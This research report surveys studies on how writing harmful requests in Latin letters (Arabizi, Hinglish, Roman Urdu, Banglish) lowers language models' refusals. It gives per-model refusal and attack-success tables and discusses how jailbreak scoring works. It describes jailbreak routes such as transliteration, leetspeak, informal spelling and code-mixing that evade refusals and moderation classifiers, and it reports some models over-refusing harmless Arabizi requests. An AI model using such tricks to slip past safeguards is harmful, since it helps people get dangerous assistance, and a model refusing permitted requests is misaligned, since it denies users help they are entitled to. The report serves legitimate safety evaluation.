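# Harmful requests in romanized Hindi, Arabic, Urdu and Bengali: how Latin-script writing changes what language models refuse

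## What romanized writing is and how a model's response to it is scored

Romanized text uses Latin letters to write a language that normally uses another script. The native scripts of the four languages in this report are Devanagari for Hindi, versions of the Arabic script for Arabic and Urdu, and the Bengali script for Bengali. But many speakers type these languages in Latin letters in messages and on social media, and they write to AI chatbots the same way.

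Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. Most research on that training has focused on English. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether a model that refuses a request in the native script also refuses it in Latin letters, and whether the answers it then gives are more harmful. These are separate questions, because the same experiment can show a large effect on refusals and a small one on harm.

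### Why people type in Latin letters, and why spellings differ

Romanized writing began as a way around missing keyboards. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (van Esch, Sarbar and colleagues, 2019), a report from the team behind Google's phone keyboard, describes how communities without good input methods for their own script made up Latin spellings for use online. Native-script keyboards are now mostly available, but people still romanize. *Sentence-Level Back-Transliteration of Romanized Indian Languages* (Kumar, Kakadiya and colleagues) notes that Indian users have these keyboards and still default to Latin letters because typing is faster and easier. Some Hindi speakers in Google's user studies also thought Latin letters were trendier because they associated them with English.

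Arabic speakers give similar reasons. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, surveyed 189 of them and sorted the free-text comments that 91 wrote. Thirteen mentioned speed, eleven mentioned the convenience of not switching keyboards when they mix languages, and three mentioned habit, with some guilt about it. Eight pointed out that some Arabs, for instance in the diaspora, cannot read the Arabic script. The survey circulated on research mailing lists and social media, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common each reason is.

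Spelling varies because nobody teaches it. Chinese has pinyin, an official Latin spelling. Most Indian languages have no conventional Latin spelling, as Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, so people write down roughly what they hear. "How are you?" might look like this:

| Written form | "How are you?" |
|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | आप कैसे हैं |
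| Hindi in Latin letters, three plausible spellings | aap kaise hain / ap kese hain / aap kaisay hen |
| Arabic in Arabic script | كيف حالك |
| Arabizi | keif 7alak |
| Scholarly transliteration of Arabic | kayfa ḥāluka |

Arabizi is informal Arabic written in Latin letters, often with digits for sounds that English lacks, such as 7 for ح and 3 for ع. Some papers call it chatspeak. Scholarly transliteration marks the same sounds with dots and lines that hardly anyone would type in a chat. It also spells out the word endings of formal Arabic, while Arabizi follows speech.

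Researchers who need thousands of romanized prompts often produce them by rule-based transliteration, which swaps letters according to a fixed table. The result can look odd because Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, and a letter table cannot restore them. For example, the table used in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024) turns صباح ("morning") into *9ba7*, omitting the first vowel, which a person typing the word might well include.

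The same word can be spelled many ways in Latin letters. Keleg and colleagues cite a count of 69 Latin spellings of the Arabic phrase for "God willing" in one collection of Algerian comments. Writers do share some conventions, at least within a country. In those comments, *ch* was about ten times as common as *sh* for the sound that begins "ship". One Latin spelling can also stand for two words. *Matar* can mean "airport" or "rain" in several Arabic dialects, and *sir* in Hindi can mean "head" or the English "sir". Even the language can be unclear. Benton and colleagues name Hindi and Urdu as a pair that readers can normally tell apart by script but can easily confuse in Latin letters.

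### Language, script and mixing

Hinglish, Roman Urdu and Banglish usually mean Hindi, Urdu and Bengali typed in Latin letters with some English words mixed in. But Gupta (2019), in *"Hinglish" Language*, defines Hinglish as a blend of Hindi and English and treats the Latin-script sense as rare. A paper on "Hinglish" may therefore be about Latin-script writing, the use of English words, or both.

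Code-mixing means using words from two languages in one sentence, and it can happen in either script. A text can therefore vary independently in its language, its script (native or Latin), and whether it includes English words.

| Language | Native script? | English words mixed in? | "I am busy at the office" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | – | I am busy at the office |
| Hindi | yes | no | मैं दफ़्तर में व्यस्त हूँ |
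| Hindi | no | no | main daftar mein vyast hoon |
| Hindi | yes | yes | मैं ऑफिस में बिज़ी हूँ |
| Hindi | no | yes | main office mein busy hoon |

To isolate the effect of romanization, a researcher has to compare the second row with the third, or the fourth with the fifth. Comparing English with Roman Urdu changes both the language and the script condition. Both use Latin letters, but these are the native script only for English, and Roman Urdu has no settled spelling. If the Urdu contains English words, the comparison also changes the language mixing. If refusals fall, the reason may be that the model is weaker in Urdu generally, and the same drop might appear in Urdu script.

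The remedy is a paired test, which presents the same request in each written form so that only the form differs. *BanglaShield* (2026) presents each Bengali prompt in native script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed version, but a program produced the last two and nobody checked them by hand. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) divides Bengali into six forms, including separate categories for romanized Bengali, Banglish and code-mixed text.

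### How a model can understand a request and still not refuse it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Tokens are words or fragments of words. A common way to make them is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the pairs that occur together most often, so frequent words become single tokens and unusual spellings stay split into several. The model receives *kaise* and *kese*, two spellings of the same Hindi word, as different token sequences, and must have learned that they are the same word.

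Safety training comes afterwards and uses far less text. Developers show the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. Some services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe before the main model answers.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) studies jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. It argues that pretraining covers more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that its safety training never touched. On text that only pretraining covered, the model can follow an instruction that it would refuse in plain English. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. Its main example is text in a computer encoding, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read but which safety training was unlikely to have included.

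In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 on harmful requests. It gave on-topic answers to under 1% of them in English and 53% in Zulu. For 79% of the requests, it gave an on-topic answer in at least one of four low-resource languages (those with little text online). In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

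Both experiments varied the language but kept to its standard written form, so they do not show how script affects refusals. They do give reason to suspect that romanized text is another gap of the kind Wei and colleagues describe. On this coverage explanation, the model understands the romanized request, but its safety training included too little romanized text for refusal to carry over. The comprehension explanation is that refusals fall because the model does not understand the request. A third position is that the script adds little or no risk.

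### What can happen to a harmful request

Counting refusals is not enough to score a model's replies, because a reply that doesn't refuse may not help either. Al Ghanim and colleagues started with refusals and found they needed more categories as they read replies to romanized Arabic. Some refusals were direct, while others gave advice, explaining that the act was illegal or offering a peaceful alternative. Of the replies that did not refuse, some were harmful and some only translated the request into English or converted it to Arabic script. Others misunderstood the request, as when one model took the word "bomb" in a request about explosives for the name of an Egyptian desert.

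In a hypothetical example, a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests in native script and then the same 100 in Latin letters.

| Outcome | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 50 |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | 6 | 28 |
| Mere translation | 2 | 15 |

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, has dropped by 40 points. The harmful compliance rate, the share to which it gives real help, has risen by 5. The other 35 points are replies that are useless to someone who wants to do harm. The 5-point rise matters, because harmful answers have more than tripled, but it is much smaller than the drop in refusals.

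Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of requests that got past refusal by the paper's own definition. If success means any reply other than a refusal, the rate in this example rises from 10% to 50%. If it means a harmful answer, the rate rises from 2% to 7%. Two papers could therefore test the same model, get the same replies and report different attack success rates.

The table also gives a rough clue about causes. Excluding misunderstandings and translations, which leaves only requests that the model either refused or answered harmfully, the harmful share rises from 2 of 92 (about 2%) to 7 of 57 (about 12%). If poor comprehension were the only cause, that share should stay roughly flat. The clue is only rough because a model can refuse in response to one alarming word without understanding the rest.

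A model can refuse very few harmful requests and still answer only a minority of them. In Yong and colleagues' test, GPT-4 refused under 5% of the requests in Hmong and gave on-topic answers to 29%. The remaining two-thirds of its replies were unclear, and many of these only identified the language or translated the request.

### Who decides whether an answer was harmful

The cheapest method is to search each reply for stock phrases of refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version, which counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 phrases, is at least ten characters long and is not an error or block message from the provider. The search is free, instantaneous and gives the same result every time, which is useful with some 215,000 replies to label. But it doesn't check whether the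 reply is of any help, so a translation of the request or gibberish can count as a successful jailbreak. A clear refusal in Roman Urdu can too, if the phrases on the list are English.

An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the reply and applies written criteria. One published set, StrongREJECT, asks whether the reply refuses (r is 1 if it does and 0 if not) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

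(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

so a refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. If success means a score above 0.5, the two ratings have to add up to at least 7.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and sent them to three small open models, giving 150 request-model pairs. Phrase search counted 144 of these as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier 94 (62.7%), and an LLM judge using the StrongREJECT criteria 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They caution that disagreement between methods does not by itself show which one is wrong, but with so many translations among the "successes", the 96.0% is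 clearly not a measure of harmful help. Large current models probably misunderstand less, so the gap between methods should be narrower for them.

The second problem they raise is that an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which is about 60% for 90 attempts.

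Studies differ on how closely LLM judges agree with people. Deng and colleagues found close agreement between GPT-4 and human raters on replies machine-translated into English, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance). In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the attack success rates from a judge and from people differed by 5 points in Hindi and 8 in Bengali, on 100 replies per language. Rates that close can still hide disagreements on individual replies that cancel out. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies in which judges agreed noticeably less with people in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi.

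Judges also disagree with each other about the replies that matter most here, those that may be incoherent or beside the point. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of the same replies from a small Llama model. For Swahili, they counted nearly the same number of unsafe replies, 129 and 133. But GPT-4o labelled 94 replies invalid, meaning incoherent or beside the point, while Claude labelled 71 invalid and counted more as safe, which made up most of the difference. For English, neither judge labelled any reply invalid.

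Romanized replies may be harder still to judge. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, had native speakers rate 72 romanized replies in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada on a 12-point scale. An LLM's scores for the same replies were off by about 4 points on average, and it gave 10.4 to one reply that the native speaker scored 3. The study measured quality rather than harm, used one rater per language and deliberately included likely failures in its sample, so the size of the error will not carry over directly to safety tests.

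Researchers still check the other methods against human readers' judgments, and Al Ghanim and colleagues used only human readers because they did not trust automatic tests with such unusual writing. Human reading is slow, and it can be inconsistent. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages, report that annotators sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. In Telugu and several other languages, models also gave mixed replies that opened with a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The institutes had both an automated judge and people label the replies, and used the human label when the two disagreed.

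## The view that safety training does not reach romanized text

Pretraining data includes many web posts and comments in romanized Hindi, Arabic, Urdu and Bengali, so a model learns this writing without anyone deciding to teach it. Developers choose the safety examples, however, and proponents of the coverage explanation say that most of these are in English and the rest are mostly in the standard script and spelling of other languages. They argue that the model therefore learns to refuse only requests that resemble those examples.

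This view applies what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization to spelling. On this account, the danger comes from the model's ability to read romanized text. A model that could not read Roman Urdu might fail to refuse a harmful request, but it would also fail to help with it.

There is some evidence for both halves of the argument. On whether models can read romanized text, *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory speech in Bengali, found that the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 96% for comprehension on romanized text and only 79% on Bengali script. The paper attributes the gap to the amount of Latin-script text on the web. The result covers one model and one kind of vocabulary, and insults may be unusually common in informal online writing.

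On the safety side, *IndicGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model for Indian languages, says that safety data for these languages often comes from English-centric sources. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) cites earlier research in which safety training in high-resource languages did little for prompts in other languages. But the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish how much romanized text their safety training contains, so for those models this half of the argument is inferred from how they behave.

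### Arabic in Latin letters, 2024

Al Ghanim and colleagues published the first test of this kind in June 2024. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an English collection that covers cybercrime, threats, misinformation and dangerous or illegal advice. They translated the requests into Arabic with GPT-3.5, proofread the translations, and used letter tables to convert them into three Latin forms: Arabizi with digits, Arabizi without digits and scholarly transliteration. They also tested the requests in English, leetspeak (English with look-alike characters swapped in), Arabic script, and Arabic script with a known jailbreak phrase added.

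They sent all seven versions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet at the lowest randomness setting and sorted the replies by hand into categories that two annotators had agreed on. The "unsafe" column below is the paper's attack success rate. It counts only clearly unsafe answers, so it is close to what this report calls the harmful compliance rate.

| Model and written form | Direct refusal | Advice refusal | Mere translation | Misunderstanding | Unsafe |
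|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 99.04% | 0% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 92.12% | 3.08% | 0% | 2.31% | 2.50% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 11.73% | 5.38% | 18.46% | 60.96% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 13.08% | 19.23% | 11.15% | 46.35% | 10.19% |
| GPT-4, scholarly transliteration | 13.27% | 22.50% | 23.46% | 28.65% | 12.12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, English | 99.42% | 0.19% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% |
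| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 98.46% | 0.77% | 0% | 0.58% | 0.19% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 34.81% | 10% | 1.35% | 52.12% | 1.92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 45.58% | 15.19% | 1.73% | 32.88% | 4.62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, scholarly transliteration | 80.19% | 10% | 0% | 7.12% | 2.88% |

GPT-4 directly refused far fewer requests in all three Latin-script forms than in Arabic script, but its unsafe answers rose by much less than its refusals fell. Out of 520 requests, it gave 13 unsafe answers in Arabic script, 18 in Arabizi with digits, 53 in Arabizi without digits and 63 in scholarly transliteration. Where it stopped refusing, it mostly misunderstood the request, translated it or gave advice. In Arabizi with digits, the form with the fewest direct refusals, it misunderstood three requests in five.

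Claude 3 Sonnet's direct refusals also fell by more than half in Arabizi, but its unsafe answers rose much less, from 1 in Arabic script to at most 24.

GPT-4 gave advice refusals to 3% of requests in Arabic script and to 22.5% in transliteration. To explain that an act is illegal, or to offer a peaceful alternative, a model has to work out roughly what the user wants. These replies suggest that GPT-4 often understood the transliterated requests, as the coverage view says. But they also show that some of its tendency to refuse survived the change of script, which makes them hard for any simple account to explain.

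At least 14% of Claude's refusals in transliteration cited copyright, although the requests did not involve copyrighted material. Claude gave the same kind of reply when the researchers asked, in transliteration, for a blog post encouraging friendship and love. Its 80% direct refusal rate in transliteration therefore probably overstates how often it recognised a harmful request, although some of the copyright replies did go on to give advice about the harmful topic.

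Leetspeak lowered GPT-4's direct refusals in English from 99% to 63% and raised its unsafe answers from 0.38% to 3.46%, so unusual spelling had some effect even in the language that safety training covers best. Leetspeak made almost no difference to Claude. Adding the jailbreak phrase to Arabic script raised GPT-4's unsafe answers to 6.35%. Arabizi without digits and scholarly transliteration each produced a higher rate without the phrase.

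Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned romanized forms of Arabic deeply in pretraining, and they call for safety training that covers all forms of a language. But they don't think a shortage of data fully explains the problem. They expected adversarial training (training on deliberate attacks) in standard Arabic to work best, and found that instructing GPT-4 in the system prompt to translate first sharply reduced its unsafe answers.

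GPT-4 looks worst on scholarly transliteration, although the paper says that Arabic speakers are more likely to use Arabizi with a chatbot. The models are also outdated. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, and both companies have since released several generations of successors. The figures show that the problem existed in 2024, but they are a poor guide to its size today.

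### Hinglish with informal spelling

Supporting the coverage view requires cases in which a model clearly understood the request and gave a harmful answer anyway. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, looked for such cases in Hinglish. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They wrote each of 460 harmful requests, from 23 categories, in English, in Hinglish, and in Hinglish with the informal spellings used in text messages.

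GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack succeeded and whether replies that did not refuse were relevant to the request. The relevance score makes the study useful here because it roughly measures comprehension. The table shows results without a jailbreak template, averaged over six randomness settings.

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Hinglish | Attack success, informally spelled Hinglish | Relevant share of non-refusals, informally spelled Hinglish |
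|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% | 74% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama stayed almost entirely on topic, and attacks on them succeeded about twice as often with informal spelling as with ordinary Hinglish. Gemma and Mistral went off topic more often, and attacks on them succeeded slightly less often with informal spelling. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, because the models that handled the text best started with the most refusals and then refused less often.

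Aswal and Jaiswal argue that models have probably seen informal spellings in web text during pretraining, while developers usually build and test safety training on standard spellings. They also traced which parts of a prompt contributed to a refusal in Llama. In the examples they examined, sensitive words contributed much less when informal spelling split them into unfamiliar tokens. They chose those examples because the attack had worked on them, so the analysis shows how a failure can happen but not how often it happens that way.

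The effect extended to OpenAI's moderation classifier, a separate safety layer, which flagged about 61% of the English requests and 7% of the informally spelled Hinglish ones.

The researchers also tested image generation. With ChatGPT, attack success rose from 20% for English requests to 65% for informally spelled Hinglish. With Nano Banana Pro, an image model based on Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 45% to 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it fell from 30% to 25%. The model itself refused far less often, but Google's moderation filter blocked more of the harmful images.

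The effects are probably not the same size for ordinary users. Aswal and Jaiswal altered spellings deliberately to provoke failures, and in all three versions they framed the text requests in a way that can weaken refusals. They also did not test a Devanagari version. The two Hinglish versions differ only in spelling, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing Hinglish with English, but it tests the effect of irregular spelling rather than of Latin script itself.

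### Two studies that cannot isolate the script

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) report even larger increases in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They gave three small open models harmful questions in English and in versions that mixed English with one of ten other languages. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful or offensive. On the general questions, the share of Phi's replies judged harmful rose from 5% to 74% with Hindi and from 3% to 65% with Bengali. Mistral's share rose from 19% to 73% with Hindi and from 20% to 64% with Bengali.

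The paper's Hindi and Bengali examples are in Latin letters, but it compares them with English and not with the same text in native script, so the test does not isolate the effect of romanization. The results for other languages suggest that romanization is not needed to explain the effect. Mixing English with German, Spanish or Portuguese, which already use Latin letters, had effects of a similar size. With German, Phi's harmful replies rose from 8% to 84%.

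Banerjee and colleagues also found that words signalling harm had less influence on the model's output in mixed sentences. A word meaning "destruction" scored 0.92 on their scale of influence in an English question, while its Hindi counterpart scored 0.33 in the mixed version. But models evidently respond to the rest of the sentence too, and not only to the alarming word. When the researchers translated only the most toxic word of an English question into Bengali, 28% of Mistral's replies were harmful, compared with 64% for fully mixed questions.

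The second study, from health informatics, is *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-4 in April 2024 with requests about self-harm, violence and drugs, using 1,000 each in English, Spanish and Hindi written in Latin letters. The paper calls GPT-4 a health LLM, though it is a general-purpose model. Human coders counted 83% of the Hindi attempts as successful, compared with 67% in English and 60% in Spanish.

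Those figures are for prompts that the researchers had disguised further, and there was no Devanagari version, so the study cannot show what effect the script had. The baseline results are more relevant. Without the disguise, attacks using a subset of the same requests succeeded less than 5% of the time in every language, including Latin-script Hindi. If GPT-4 had never learned to refuse harmful requests in romanized Hindi, that figure should have been much higher. Either some of its safety training carried over, or it misunderstood many of the requests.

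### Later tests in Arabizi and romanized Hindi

Tests that compare scripts have also found fewer refusals for romanized text. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten open models on 200 harmful requests per script. In all ten, the refusal rate was between 22.5 and 89 percentage points lower in Arabizi than in Arabic script. Llama 3.1 8B refused 91% of the requests in Arabic script and 11.5% in Arabizi. Refusals also dropped sharply when a rule-based system romanized Hindi requests written in Devanagari, and the paper cites a similar finding for Roman Urdu by Jamil and Rafi (2026).

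These results establish that refusals fall, but not that the coverage view correctly explains why. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) come closer to testing that explanation in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They gave five models additional safety training in standard Arabic, using translated harmful requests paired with refusals and a larger number of helpful answers to harmless requests. Then they measured how far the new refusals carried over to Arabizi.

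Before this training, the models refused 86% to 95% of 210 harmful requests in standard Arabic and 23% to 84% of the same requests in Arabizi. The next table shows what the training changed. Its standard Arabic column comes from a different set of 1,254 harmful requests, so the sizes of the gains can be compared only roughly.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, standard Arabic | Harmful requests refused, Arabizi | Harmless requests refused, Arabizi |
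|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% → 92.3% | 70.0% → 74.8% | 45.0% → 43.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7% → 90.0% | 43.8% → 53.3% | 3.3% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% → 92.8% | 83.8% → 88.6% | 49.6% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1% → 92.8% | 22.9% → 34.8% | 14.6% → 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% → 92.4% | 30.0% → 43.3% | 8.3% → 11.2% |

After training, refusal rates rose in all five models, by 5 to 13 points in Arabizi and 6 to 23 points in standard Arabic. So the strict version of the coverage view, that refusals learned in one script have no effect in another, looks wrong. A weaker version is still plausible, because three of the five models refused fewer than 55% of harmful Arabizi requests after training, while all five refused about 90% or more in standard Arabic.

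ALLaM and Llama kept refusing most harmful requests in Arabizi, but they also refused roughly half of the harmless ones. Before the extra training, ALLaM refused 11% of the harmless requests in standard Arabic and 45% in Arabizi. The coverage view doesn't obviously predict these extra refusals, because a model that had merely never learned to refuse Arabizi would answer too many requests. The two models seem less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Arabizi, which sounds more like a comprehension problem.

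The study measures refusal and does not show how harmful the remaining Arabizi answers were. People reviewed 44 replies, in several forms of Arabic, that did not effectively refuse a harmful request. They judged 25 to be harmful and the rest to be mixed, confused or safely redirected. Only ten of these replies were in Arabizi, too few for Zbib and colleagues to report separately. The automatic judge agreed with people on 77.5% of Arabizi replies, compared with about 90% of those in standard Arabic. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi, and reviewers found it natural or mostly natural in 22 of 30 cases.

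For newer commercial models, the best evidence concerns a different decision, whether to open a web page that supplies harmful help. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models that can open web pages 296 harmful requests, each with the address of such a page, and recorded whether the model opened it. To test whether script mattered, they repeated the Hindi requests in a rule-based Latin transliteration.

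| Model | Pages opened, Hindi in Devanagari | Pages opened, Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.9% | 88.5% |
| Average | 43.4% | 69.7% |

The English average was 39.1%. Switching from English to Hindi in Devanagari added about 4 points, and switching from Devanagari to Latin letters added another 26. The same four models opened pages for 43.9% of Chinese requests in characters and 74.4% of those in pinyin. Pinyin has an official spelling, so irregular spelling cannot be the only cause of the increase.

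A model that opens a page can still refuse to give a harmful answer after reading it. A model that only half understands a request might also open the page to find out what the user wants, so these figures fit the comprehension explanation as well. But they show that safeguards in models much newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet can still depend on script.

*Indi-RomCoM* (2026) bears on the view less directly. It tested models on romanized Indian languages mixed with English, and most scored below 50% at detecting toxic text. The paper attributes this to safety data being in English. But the same models also did worse on average across its other tasks, such as mathematics and paraphrasing, so weaker comprehension may account for part of the failure. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 68.7% on those tasks in English to 61.2% in the most heavily mixed text.

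*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) is more reassuring. It sent 500 harmful prompts in dialectal Arabic to seven models, and between 0.2% and 4.6% of the replies were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus together produced four unsafe replies out of 1,000. Dialect, like romanized writing, departs from the standard language that safety examples usually use, and the models evidently still refused most of the requests. The study sampled prompts by dialect and type of harm but not by script, so it does not show whether the models would also refuse them in Latin letters.

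### What the view predicts

Suppose a model gets better at reading romanized text, but its developers add no romanized safety examples. If the coverage explanation is right, the model will now give harmful answers to many requests it used to misunderstand, and its harmful compliance rate will rise. If poor comprehension was the whole problem, it should refuse those requests instead.

The 2024 Arabic results show some signs of both. GPT-4 misunderstood 61% of requests in Arabizi with digits, 46% in Arabizi without digits and 29% in scholarly transliteration. Across the same three forms, its unsafe answers rose from 3% to 10% to 12%, as the coverage view predicts. Claude 3 Sonnet also misunderstood fewer requests in transliteration than in Arabizi without digits (7% against 33%), but its direct refusals rose from 46% to 80% and its unsafe answers fell from 4.6% to 2.9%. The odd copyright refusals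 can explain only part of that improvement.

Nawal and colleagues made a broader comparison across languages in their standard written forms. They separately asked each model to summarise the requests in English to test whether it understood them. Among six open models, harmful answers after opening a page were more common in languages the model understood better (a correlation of 0.42). Among the four commercial models, the correlation was negative (−0.39), but this could be due to chance.

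On requests they had understood, the commercial models also gave harmful answers more often in Chinese and Hindi (72%) than in English (50%). So a model can understand a request in another language and still be less likely to refuse it than in English, which is the core of the coverage view. This comparison does not show whether the same holds between two scripts of one language.

If this view is correct, the remedy is to add romanized text to safety training. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for people who build models for mixed-language text, recommends including code-mixed attacks in that training. According to *Recoverable but Unused*, training on more scripts should fix the problem if safety depends on the script, and should do nothing if the model cannot read the request. The paper reports that its own measurements fit neither explanation. Zbib and colleagues used only standard Arabic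 for their harmful training examples. They say the lack of Arabizi examples plausibly contributed to the weak transfer, but that this remains a hypothesis until someone trains a model with native Arabizi.

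## The view that models understand romanized text less well

The comprehension explanation is that models refuse fewer harmful requests in romanized text because they understand it less well. Models also translate and classify romanized text less accurately than the same text in native script, and safety training has little to do with either task. A model that can't tell a request is about forgery has no basis for refusing it, but it can't give useful help either.

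### Pregnancy questions on WhatsApp

The most detailed evidence comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which used messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent on WhatsApp to a maternal-health nonprofit in India. The sample contained 3,153 messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Eight models sorted each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell, and the researchers compared the results with human annotators' labels. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, several large open models and Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages.

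The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. For the emergency label, precision is the share of messages the model labelled as emergencies that were real emergencies, and recall is the share of real emergencies that it labelled correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. The weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving more weight to more common labels.

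Every model scored lowest on romanized messages. Among the five strongest, the average drop from native script was 1 to 8 points, and Sarvam-M lost nearly 7 despite its specialisation. The averages combine languages with very different results, as the weighted F1 scores of two models show.

| Language | GPT-4o, native script | GPT-4o, Latin letters | Qwen3 80B, native script | Qwen3 80B, Latin letters |
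|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |

Nepali had the most consistent losses across models, often above 15 points and as high as 24. Some models also lost 20 points or more in Kannada and Telugu.

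Different people wrote the native-script and romanized messages, so the romanized ones might have been harder to classify for reasons other than script. To test this, the researchers took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had labelled by urgency. GPT-4o translated each prompt into both scripts of all six languages, which kept the medical content the same. Five models scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points, about the same as on the real messages.

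This makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to the content of the messages. But it may understate how hard real messages are, because GPT-4o probably spells more regularly than a worried parent typing on a phone. The gaps for Hindi and Punjabi were smaller on HealthBench than on the real messages, while those for Kannada and Telugu stayed large.

Romanization mainly made the models less certain. On average, four of the strongest models called 12.8% of non-emergencies too vague in native script and 25.2% in Latin script. For emergencies, the share called too vague rose from 11.9% to 19.4%. But the share of emergencies they correctly identified hardly changed (66.8% against 65.4%), because they also mistook fewer emergencies for routine questions. In a safety test, the equivalent would be a model asking what the user means, which lowers the refusal rate without helping anyone do harm.

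### Restating a message and still getting it wrong

One user asked in romanized Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o correctly described this as a general inquiry about the eighth month, but then labelled it too vague to classify. It labelled similar questions in English and in Marathi script as non-emergencies.

To find out how common such cases were, Khullar and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each romanized message Qwen got wrong, GPT-5.1 read the reasoning and judged whether Qwen had understood the message. GPT-5.1's verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts in about 86% of a sample.

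| Language | Errors on real romanized messages | Qwen misunderstood the message | Qwen understood it but chose the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 234 | 27% | 73% |
| Punjabi | 73 | 53% | 47% |
| Marathi | 62 | 61% | 39% |
| Nepali | 32 | 66% | 34% |
| Telugu | 153 | 74% | 26% |
| Kannada | 103 | 81% | 19% |

The misunderstandings can be serious. In an example from GPT-5.1's instructions, a woman seven months pregnant writes that she cannot feel the baby move, and the model reads this as a message about a seven-month-old baby. But in Hindi, the only one of this report's languages in the table, most errors came after the model had understood the message.

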